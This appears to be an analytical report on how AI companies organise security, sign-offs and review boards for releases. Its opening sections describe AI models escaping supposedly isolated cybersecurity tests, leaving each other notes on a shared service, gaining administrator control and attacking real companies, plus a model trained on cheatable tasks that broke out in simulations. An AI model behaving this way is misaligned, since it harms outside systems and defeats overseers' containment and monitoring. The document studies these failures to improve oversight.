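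In April, Anthropic's security team had begun directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, and the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". This is a weakness to expect of a central team. It strengthened the systems it could see, while the dangerous one belonged to a supplier. Anthropic maintains that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, which is fair as a description of its own network. It also concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

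Both companies then changed how they work with others. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and asked its partners to adopt new practices, which it also follows. Someone must now verify the network settings before every evaluation, and partners must confirm that each task can be solved. Prompts should specify what a model must not do, rather than what it supposedly cannot do. Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up and assumptions with customers, and is forming an internal team to challenge its beliefs about containment.

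These practices leave much of the checking to the partner that builds the environment. Anthropic has also promised more rigorous assurance work with its suppliers. This work could matter more than the written rules if Anthropic's own staff test the connection, because a supplier that misunderstands what a customer wants may check carefully for the wrong thing.

### Early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its own test environment, with no contractor between the people who built it and the people who depended on it. To reduce outside access, the company let models fetch software through a shared internal service instead of connecting directly to the internet. But the service itself could reach the internet, and models found previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI now accepts that blocking direct access is not enough when a model can reach shared services that can connect to the internet.

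OpenAI, in its technical report on the incident, describes several occasions on which staff saw part of the problem:

- Around 26 May 2026, an internal team saw a model using the shared service as a message board, where models in separate runs left one another notes. The team also saw forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
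- On 5 July, responders investigating an outage found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, and over two days they blocked the flaws they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

At the time of the July repairs, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the message board existed or understand why the models' communication mattered. Models reached the internet again on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI linked the attack to its models.

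The people who saw the warnings and the leaders who did not have them worked for the same company, and some of them worked on the same kind of incident. Moving security engineers into model teams would not have been enough to fix this, because someone also had to pass the observation on and someone had to recognise that it was serious. A security responder could see the evidence from July as a compromised server, which the team repaired. An alignment specialist might have asked why models in separate tests were cooperating. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

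The people who maintained the test questions had other information relevant to security. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and the test's creators have said that some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that models discussed on the message board. An impossible task spoils a measurement of ability, but a security engineer would see that it gives a persistent model a reason to start looking for a way out.

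In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out tighter isolation and wider monitoring. OpenAI had previously monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest, not every training run and test in which models used tools. When the new system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems or restart them.

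OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But an alert had already reached responders in June, so the rule about pausing may matter more than faster detection. The monitoring also needs a lot of computing power, roughly 20 per cent of the amount used to run the models it covers.

The incident was not the only reason for the changes. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), and the company had also concluded that an unreleased model might have critical hacking abilities. The account of who knew what comes from OpenAI itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days that outside investigators spent at the company, but its subject was the models'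 behaviour.

### Separating the teams from the models

Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The misunderstanding with Irregular was therefore a necessary cause, but it doesn't explain how the models behaved once they were online. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Mythos 5 kept producing reasons to conclude that it was in a simulation.

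In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment one. It revised that view in September and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Anthropic then ran several models through a simulated version of a misconfigured test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. The set-up was the same for each, so the difference comes from the models and not from how the company organises its security staff.

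At OpenAI, team boundaries probably had less effect on the first escape than on how long the problem lasted. The models escaped through flaws that nobody knew about, so better communication between departments would not have revealed them. But about six weeks passed between the internal team's first observation and the models' return to the internet on 8 July.

A mistake by someone who writes training tasks may also become a problem for the security team months later, when the trained model breaks rules. This blurs the distinction between organisational and model failures. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the same model misbehaved less before this training. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training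 tasks in April and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents.

No single arrangement of security staff would cover all of this. A central team is best placed to run shared services and incident response, because only it can connect events in different projects. Embedded engineers are probably most useful in the teams that build test environments or give models tools, where a design choice can become a vulnerability within days. Other teams may need only a trained contact, if the training covers both attacks on models and the models' own behaviour. Under any arrangement, a named person should try to reach the internet from inside each supposedly sealed environment before a test begins, including suppliers' environments.

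## How the errors of several approvers combine

A company that adds a security sign-off to those from engineering and legal gets one more chance to catch a serious flaw before release. If one objection is enough to stop a release, a flawed one goes out only when every approver misses the flaw. This is the usual argument that more sign-offs reduce risk. It depends on approvers catching flaws their colleagues miss, working as hard alongside others as they would alone, and judging the release by the right test. If any of these conditions fails, an extra sign-off may add little safety or none, and it will still hold back some sound releases.

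### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose that an approver passes a flawed release with probability *q* and a sound one with probability *p*. The approver's rate of false approvals is then *q*, and the rate of false rejections is 1 − *p*. Suppose also that *n* such approvers judge independently, so that one person's mistake about a release makes a colleague's mistake about it neither more nor less likely. If all of them must agree, the chances of release are:

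flawed release: qⁿ

sound release: pⁿ

If any one approval is enough, a release fails only when everybody rejects it, and the chances become:

flawed release: 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

sound release: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The economists Sah and Stiglitz used this contrast to compare central planning with free markets in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They called the first arrangement a hierarchy, since a project needs approval at every level, and the second a polyarchy, since any of several units can go ahead with a project alone. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extended the analysis to committees that approve a project when at least *k* of their *n* members do.

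Take again 100 proposed releases, of which 10 have a serious flaw, and give every approver a *q* of 0.3 and a *p* of 0.95. On average, the different rules produce these results:

| Rule | Flawed releases let through (of 10) | Sound releases held back (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 3 | 4.5 |
| Two approvers, both must agree | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| Three approvers, all must agree | 0.3 | 12.8 |
| Three approvers, any two are enough | 2.2 | 0.7 |
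| Three approvers, any one is enough | 6.6 | 0.01 |

Three approvers who must all agree let through less than a tenth as many flawed releases as one approver, but they hold back almost three times as many sound ones. Going from two approvers to three stops another 0.63 flawed releases and holds back another 4.1 sound ones. Leaving aside reviewers' time and delays, the third approver is therefore worth having if a flawed release does more than about 6.4 times as much damage as the loss of a sound one. The developer of a model that could break into other companies' systems would easily meet that condition, but a shop that risks showing the wrong opening hours would not.

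The answer also depends on how many proposals are flawed. If only one release in 100 had a serious flaw, a flawed release would have to do about 71 times as much damage to justify the third approver, because nearly every release that person blocked would be sound. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a committee should require more agreement when the projects it receives are worse. A company whose teams seldom propose flawed releases therefore has less reason to require additional approvals.

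Approvers can judge a release at the same time or one after another. If all must agree, both methods give the same result, but in a sequence later approvers don't have to evaluate releases that earlier ones rejected. A sequence takes longer, and in the example it saves only about 29 of 300 evaluations, because most releases are sound and reach the last approver.

The calculation assumes that all three approvers look for the same flaws. In that case, letting any two of them decide looks like the best rule in the table for most purposes, because it produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single approver. It would be a poor rule for cross-team sign-off, because a lawyer, a security engineer and a safety researcher look for different flaws. If only the security engineer can see a vulnerability, the other two will outvote the engineer every time.

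### Evidence from mutual funds

Few organisations have the records needed to test this theory, which must show what projects they turned down and how those projects would have done. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, found such records in mutual funds. American funds must report their holdings every quarter, so a researcher can see which shares a fund bought, which it passed over, and what happened to the price of both.

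The study covered 609 funds and 153,457 decisions to buy shares between late 2004 and early 2007. Csaszar used analysts' descriptions to sort the funds into those with a single manager (324), those whose managers had to agree (233), and those whose managers each bought shares independently (52). A bad approval was a purchase that did worse than the average of the shares the fund could have bought, and a missed opportunity was a share that beat that average but that the fund didn't buy. To compare funds that bought different numbers of shares from different lists, Csaszar measured each fund's errors against those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same list.

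The results matched the pattern Sah and Stiglitz predicted. Funds whose managers acted independently bought an average of 26 different shares a quarter, compared with 16 for funds whose managers had to agree. The independent managers' funds missed fewer good shares and bought more bad ones. Both differences were about 0.15 of the standard deviation among the random portfolios. Funds with a single manager fell in between, although their results did not differ significantly from those of the funds that required agreement.

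But the total of the two kinds of error was about the same under all three arrangements, and no better than chance. Share prices are so hard to predict that a fund manager's *p* is barely higher than *q*. When approvers have so little information, requiring agreement mostly means approving less. People who test AI systems should be able to tell flawed releases from sound ones far better than anyone can pick shares, so extra approvers could reduce the total error. Even so, a company that adds a sign-off and then has fewer bad releases may just be releasing less.

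The study has weaknesses as a test of the theory. Where an analyst named several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that they had to agree. Hardly any fund changed its arrangement during the period, so the study compares different funds rather than the same fund before and after a change. Csaszar did find some evidence that the decision rule itself affected errors. The arrangement made no detectable difference to errors in selling, and fund managers said in interviews that they buy after deliberation but often sell semi-automatically. Nobody measured whether managers of the same fund tended to make the same mistakes, which matters most for sign-offs.

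Csaszar also mentions that new product proposals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, often went through more than 40 reviews before they reached the chief executive. If 40 independent reviewers each passed 95 per cent of sound proposals, only about 13 per cent would pass all 40 reviews. Either Procter & Gamble was rejecting most of its sound proposals, or the reviewers were not judging independently. Many of them may have approved a proposal because it had already passed so many reviews.

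### When everyone reads the same report

Approvers often rely on the same test results instead of testing the system themselves. At the retailer, three people could have read the fraud detector's test reports carefully and all approved the launch, and adding a fourth careful reader would not necessarily have stopped it.

To see how much this matters, suppose that 20 per cent of serious flaws leave no trace in the test report, so that every approver misses them. Keep each approver's overall record the same as before, with 30 per cent of flawed releases passed. Each approver must then miss 12.5 per cent of the flaws that the report does reveal, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. If all *n* approvers must agree, the chance that a flawed release gets through is:

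0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125ⁿ

However large *n* becomes, this never falls below 0.2.

| Approvers, all of whom must agree | Flawed releases let through if errors are independent | Flawed releases let through if 20% of flaws are invisible | Sound releases held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 20.4 |

Three approvers now let through about seven times as many flawed releases as the independence formula predicts. The second approver still helps, but the third stops only about one more flawed release in every 900 proposals, while holding back about 37 sound ones. Each approver misses 30 per cent of flaws in both cases, so a company could not find the problem in their individual records. It would have to check whether its approvers miss the same flaws.

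Better evidence would prevent many more flawed releases than a fourth approver would. If one of the three approvers ran a separate test that caught 70 per cent of all flaws, whether or not the report mentioned them, the three together would let through about 0.6 flawed releases instead of 2. Besides relying on the same report, approvers may make the same mistakes because they answer to the same manager.

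Approvers can also do better than the independence formula predicts if they divide the search between them. Suppose the ten flaws fall equally into three fields, and each of three specialists catches 90 per cent of the flaws in one field and none in the others. Each specialist then catches only 30 per cent of all the flaws. Three independent approvers with that catch rate would let through 3.4 of the ten flaws, but the specialists let through only one. This is the best argument for asking several functions to sign. Dividing the search works only if each specialist can block the release and the fields together cover every flaw that matters. A flaw that arises from the way two parts fit together, as the fraud detector's did, may fall outside every field.

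Specialists may also need to know more about each other's findings than a signature conveys. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, committee members pass on only a yes or no, because sharing and reconsidering everything they know would take too much effort. Sign-off forms often work the same way, so two approvers who each knew of only one of the retailer's faults might both sign.

### Whether approvers try less hard

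The formulas treat *q* as a fixed property of each approver, but someone who knows that four other people will look at a release may spend less time on it. Sah and Stiglitz recognised that people's errors may depend on how much they spend on gathering information, and that this may vary with the form of organisation, but they left this out of their model. They did show that the presence of other voters often gives an approver no reason to vote differently. This holds if an approver's evidence favours approval for at least half of good projects and at most half of bad ones, as it does in the example. That result concerns how people vote on the evidence they have, and does not show that they will look for more.

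Effort would have to fall a long way to cancel the benefit of extra approvers completely. If errors are independent, each of three approvers would have to catch only about 33 per cent of flaws, instead of 70, for the three to do no better than the original one. Each would then pass 67 per cent of flawed releases, and 0.67³ is about 0.3. If some flaws are invisible to everyone, as in the earlier calculation, the break-even catch rate rises to 40 per cent. Smaller losses of effort still remove much of the benefit. With independent errors, three approvers who each catch half of the flaws let through 1.25 of the ten, more than two diligent approvers would.

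Open-source programmers have a saying, which Eric Raymond called Linus's law, that "many eyes make all bugs shallow". *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) tested it on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The researchers analysed 159,254 code reviews, in which programmers examine one another's changes, and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even when the researchers accounted for file size.

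This does not show that extra reviewers made the code worse. Difficult and exposed code probably attracts more reviewers, just as difficult parts of Windows Vista may have attracted more engineers. Important files also change more often, and each change is another chance to add a reviewer and to introduce a flaw. A file can therefore have many reviewers over its lifetime even if only one person reviewed each change. Meneely had already found, in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, that files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have a vulnerability. To measure the effect of an extra approver, researchers would have to assign different numbers of reviewers to similar changes.

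The Chromium study is more informative about who should review. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. The same objection applies to some extent, because experienced reviewers may choose what they work on. But they would presumably be sent to the riskier files, which would make their record look worse. For a company choosing between a third general reviewer and one with security experience, these results favour the latter.

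Experiments with AI agents allow closer control. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why groups of agents sometimes act less safely than one agent running the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to put either safety or cost first.

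A team of one project manager agent and eight programmer agents usually made less safe choices than a single agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and five or less for the other two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They take the idea partly from Darley and Latané's 1968 research on bystanders in emergencies. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams ran the test less often, so they noticed the harm less often, and they were less likely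 to act when they did notice it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers also tested an arrangement very close to a sign-off, in which a programmer agent could not finish its part of the work until a reviewer approved it. The reviewer was a separate agent, a fellow programmer or the project manager, and had either ordinary instructions or instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these six versions reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety.

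Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, although the results were uneven for two of the five models. The only reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the project manager shared with everyone. The specification seems to have worked differently. It made agents' choices more cautious but did not make them test more.

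These findings fit the worry about sign-offs well, but they don't prove it. The agents mostly split the work of building a system, whereas human approvers usually judge a finished one. All the agents were versions of Claude, and an AI reviewer running the same model as the programmer may share the programmer's blind spots as well as its reluctance to interfere. The explanation is also less well supported outside the sepsis task. When agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, differences in testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

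The failure of the approval gates is still the most direct experimental evidence on whether adding approvals makes a group safer. It suggests that a company with several approvers should make one of them responsible for the whole system and give that person the time to test it and the authority to require changes. Asking everyone to take responsibility is easier, but it was among the measures that failed.

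### Agreement on the wrong test

In August 2025, Reuters revealed Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, as Global News reported in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, had more than 200 pages and set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. It permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false information about a public figure if they added a disclaimer. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

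Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the passages about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them after questions from Reuters. He said that such conversations should never have been allowed and that Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualises children, but he acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters questioned, and it declined to release the new version.

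In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz, the reporter who obtained the document, said Meta regarded the passages as a mistake that senior policy staff had never meant to authorise. He found this hard to reconcile with the text, which gave sample replies and the reasons for accepting them. The rules also prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, which suggests that somebody had thought about where to set the limit.

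If Meta's account is right, several functions approved rules that contradicted the company's own policies, and either nobody compared the two or nobody acted on the difference. In a 200-page document, each function may have read the parts that concerned it and trusted the others to check the rest. If the account is wrong, the approvers read the passages and found them acceptable by whatever test they were using. A lawyer might ask whether a reply breaks the law, and an engineer whether contractors can apply the rule consistently. A reply can pass both tests and still be something that no adult should say to a child. In the formula, every approver's *q* for this flaw was 1, so the product was also 1, however many approvers there were.

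A mistake in a standard also spreads to later checks. Horwitz described the document as one that Meta was using to train its model. A contractor who followed it carefully would have marked a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, and a second contractor checking the work would have agreed. More reviewers would have applied the rule more consistently without making any child safer. Catching the error required someone to question the rule itself, as a journalist eventually did.

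Outsiders can't tell from this case how often such approvals fail, because they know about the passages that got through but not about any that the lawyers or the ethicist removed from earlier drafts. US Senator Hawley (2025) wrote to Meta asking for every draft, and said he intended to find out who had approved the policies and how long they had been in effect. Those records could help show which approvers missed the passages, which accepted them, and which objected without success.

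Documents from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta indicate that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls. One employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for the controls and that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Meta accused the state of "cherry picking documents" to give an inaccurate picture. If the state's account is correct, safety staff had already found the problem, and adding another reviewer without the power to stop the launch would have made no difference.

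## Review boards for high-risk deployments

Approvers who sign separately may never hear about each other's findings. A review board brings them into the same discussion, where someone at the retailer might notice that the leaking chatbot and the faulty fraud detector are more dangerous together. That is a good reason to prefer a board to separate sign-offs. The main reason to doubt boards is the record of ordinary software companies, which have long used similar ones.

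### Four choices

A company that sets up a review board has to decide who sits on it, what triggers a review, whether the board's decisions are advisory or binding, and how its members vote.

AI ethics boards have typically had between 5 and 22 members. A larger board covers more fields but finds it harder to meet and to agree. Members' available time may matter more than their number. A member who serves an hour or two a week can comment on a policy but can't study a new model's test results closely enough to notice what the testers missed.

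A risk score, a type of use or a request from the developers can trigger a board review. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission describes a trigger based on use. Staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of any "sensitive use", such as one that could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Without a firm trigger, a company can bypass its board. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board for its policing products. In June 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the 11 members resigned.

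Whether a review board can bind the company depends partly on the board's legal powers. Senior managers can usually overrule or close a board made up of their own staff, regardless of the board's charter. A company can instead sign a contract with an outside board, as Meta did with the Oversight Board that rules on Facebook and Instagram posts. But if the company breaks the contract, it will probably have to pay compensation rather than carry out the board's decision. Rights built into a company's shares or corporate charter are easier to enforce, but few companies want to grant them. An advisory board can still publish its advice or resign in protest, which works best against a company that worries about its reputation.

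A review board's voting rules affect whether a release goes ahead when members disagree or are absent. Suppose a board of nine needs a two-thirds majority, or six votes, to act. If the board must vote to approve a release, four members with doubts can block it. If the release goes ahead unless the board votes to stop it, even five members with doubts, a majority of the board, can't prevent it. When too few members attend a meeting, a release that needs approval is delayed, but one that needs only a lack of objection goes ahead.

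### Ethics committees and responsible officers

Research ethics committees at universities and hospitals, called institutional review boards in the United States, examine proposed studies to protect participants. An AI review board has a wider subject, because a system can harm people who never took part in any study. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 practitioners about how their organisations oversee AI, and none considered a research ethics committee sufficient. Six named specific limits: such committees deal only with research, often exempt projects that use existing data, and have no means of monitoring a system for years after launch. One health organisation required both kinds of review and kept them separate.

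The other alternative is a single responsible officer, often a chief AI officer or chief data officer. Four of the 17 interviewees worked in organisations with such an officer, and three of those organisations also had a board. An officer can decide quickly, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible. But one person may not know enough about every relevant field, or may be overworked, have a conflict of interest, or leave. Relying on an officer alone still seems to be common. Hadley and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of more than 850 organisations in which 56 per cent relied solely on a chief data officer or someone similar for responsible use of AI.

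A company can have a review board recommend and an executive decide, as OpenAI does with its Safety Advisory Group. The executive is responsible for the decision, and the board supplies knowledge that one person is unlikely to have.

### Eight boards in health, finance, technology and government

Eight of the 17 interviewees said their organisation had a review board for algorithms or AI, though each organisation had its own name for it. The boards differed on all four of the choices above.

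| Sector | Members | What they reviewed | Could the board say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, people from industry and nonprofits | Depended on risk | No |
| Technology | At least one technical and one sociotechnical member | Documentation | No |
| Health | One-third from leadership | Everything | Yes, by majority vote |
| Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Documentation | Yes, by unanimous vote |
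| Health | A regulatory expert, a biostatistician, an operational leader and others as needed | Everything | Yes, by decision of the co-chairs |
| Health | Clinicians | Whatever developers asked them to | No |
| Finance (two boards) | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists | Everything, in more depth for higher risks | Yes, by consensus |

Five of the eight boards, all in health or finance, could refuse a system. Banks and hospitals already had people whose job was to examine risky models or treatments, and ten interviewees considered it important to build AI oversight into these arrangements. The technology company's board had no decision-making power. Six interviewees described enforcing responsibility as a major challenge, especially where a board could not refuse a system.

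Only two people gave approval times. In finance, a low-risk model could get approval almost at once, while a complex one took between two weeks and a month. In health, approval of a tool that worked with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. These times vary widely, but two accounts are too few to establish what is typical of either industry. AI also changes quickly enough that a supplier may replace a tool's model before the hospital finishes a year-long review.

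Running the boards also took effort. Five relied on volunteers, and one interviewee had trouble getting timely work from people whose main jobs came first. Boards of 12 or more sometimes passed reviews to subcommittees of three or four. One organisation had required every developer to present a report to the board in person, but dropped the requirement because scheduling was too hard. On four of the eight boards, members did most of their work by reading documents separately. This saves time but loses some of the shared discussion that a board offers over separate sign-offs.

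The most common complaint was tension between responsible use of AI and profit, which 13 of the 17 interviewees described. Seven said that people in their organisations saw oversight as a cost because it slowed development. But two interviewees, from finance and healthcare, said their organisations would not compromise on oversight even when it was expensive, because the welfare of patients and customers and the organisation's reputation were at stake.

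Nobody had a settled way to tell whether a board was working. Some organisations counted reviews, approvals or overdue findings, and one interviewee regarded the absence of public failures as success, but no one could give a threshold for good performance. Two people wanted to count the mistakes that reviewers caught. This would be more informative, although a low count could mean careful developers or inattentive reviewers. The lack of a good measure also affects staff, because a team that prevents an accident has no visible result to point to. One interviewee said that people in these roles were often among the first to lose their jobs.

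Hadley and colleagues' seventeen interviews show that binding boards exist outside the largest technology companies and take very different forms, but they can't establish how common such boards are. The researchers recruited people through personal contacts, social media and two conferences, one of them devoted to fairness and accountability, so the sample probably leans towards organisations that take the subject seriously. Even if the eight boards were a random sample, the usual margin of error would put the share of boards that can say no anywhere from about 24 to 91 per cent.

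Hadley and colleagues also suggest that boards are among the more effective forms of internal oversight. Their interviews support only the weaker claim that practitioners liked boards. Seven of the nine people without a board thought one would be promising for their organisation. The researchers deliberately chose technical staff, who may not see everything a board does, and the published results do not include how often any of the five binding boards had refused a system.

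### A board shared by two companies

Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so a new model can reach the public through either company. Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021, in an October statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. Staff from both companies prepared detailed records of how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then separately reviewed the model as part of a finished product. The companies had used the joint process for several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft did not describe how board members voted or what would happen if the companies disagreed about going ahead.

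Much of what outsiders know about the board comes from a dispute over whether Microsoft bypassed it. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

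Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the former employees' criticisms only in general terms, saying the company was proud of its safety record and its scientific approach to risk.

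Microsoft later changed its account and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. In 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft had deployed a version of the model in India before the board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

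It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against it, but also that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leaders about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from less senior staff or was about Bing in general. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a general warning like this, and Microsoft went ahead despite it.

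*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that in winter 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the joint safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a different model to skip the safety board. AI Directory adds that Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer and made sure the board reviewed the model anyway.

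OpenAI's later directors have rejected Toner's account of events at the company. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury in Musk's case sided with OpenAI, but Musk's complaint was mainly about the company's turn towards profit, so the verdict does not settle what happened with the safety board.

These episodes concern whether a model reached the board and whether other people knew the board's decision. They don't show how well the board judged models. A board that spans two companies is especially prone to these problems, because no single manager can order both companies to wait. Software that blocks a model's release until an approval is recorded could have helped, because nobody would have had to learn of a missing review from customers' complaints. OpenAI's directors could also have checked the record instead of relying on what an executive told them.

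It is unclear whether the joint board still exists. Microsoft now has its own *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose February 2026 version has sections on deployment decisions and oversight. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Each company can now review a model without the other, which makes a joint board less necessary. Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) announced in February that the terms of their partnership had not changed since October 2025, but neither this nor their separate frameworks establish whether the board is still in place.

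### How often change boards say no

Software companies call their version of a review board a change advisory board. Its members, typically managers and specialists from outside the team that wrote the software, approve proposed changes to live systems. Because companies make thousands of these changes, researchers can compare the results of different review arrangements.

The 2019 *State of DevOps* report by DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software, found that approval by an outside board or a senior manager was associated with slower delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower change failure rate. DORA recommends instead that a colleague check each change while the team is working on it, and that teams use automated tests to check for faults before and after it goes live. The findings are therefore evidence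 against approval by people far from the work, but not against review by a second person.

The surveys are correlational, and respondents describe their own organisations. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since DORA observes that organisations often add approvals when their systems become unstable. If the companies with the worst problems are the most likely to set up a board, a board that reduced failures could still look useless in a survey because its company had more failures to begin with.

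*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, draws on financial firms' own operating records. It covers more than a million changes made in 2019, with detailed figures from 23 firms. Across all types of change, 1.6 per cent caused an incident. The firms made nearly 68,000 "major" changes, which they considered high in risk or impact and which usually needed a review board's approval. About 2,600 incidents followed these changes, a rate of 3.8 per cent. The boards approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected none all year.

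Major changes probably failed more often because they were harder, not because a board had reviewed them. Firms told the FCA that these changes were complex and difficult to break into smaller parts. The high approval rate doesn't show how many incidents the boards prevented, because nobody knows how the rejected changes would have turned out. For example, if a board rejected 80 of 1,000 major changes and 3.8 per cent of the other 920 caused an incident, there would be about 35 incidents. If all 80 rejected changes were faulty, the board would have cut the number of incidents from 115 to 35. If they were no worse than the rest, it would have prevented only about three incidents and held up 77 sound changes.

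A board that rejects nothing may still prevent incidents by leading teams to prepare more carefully, or by stopping two departments from changing connected systems on the same night. The FCA compares this coordinating role to flight control and distinguishes it from assurance. A company that wants a board mainly for coordination may be satisfied with this, but it shouldn't treat the board's approval as evidence that a release is safe.

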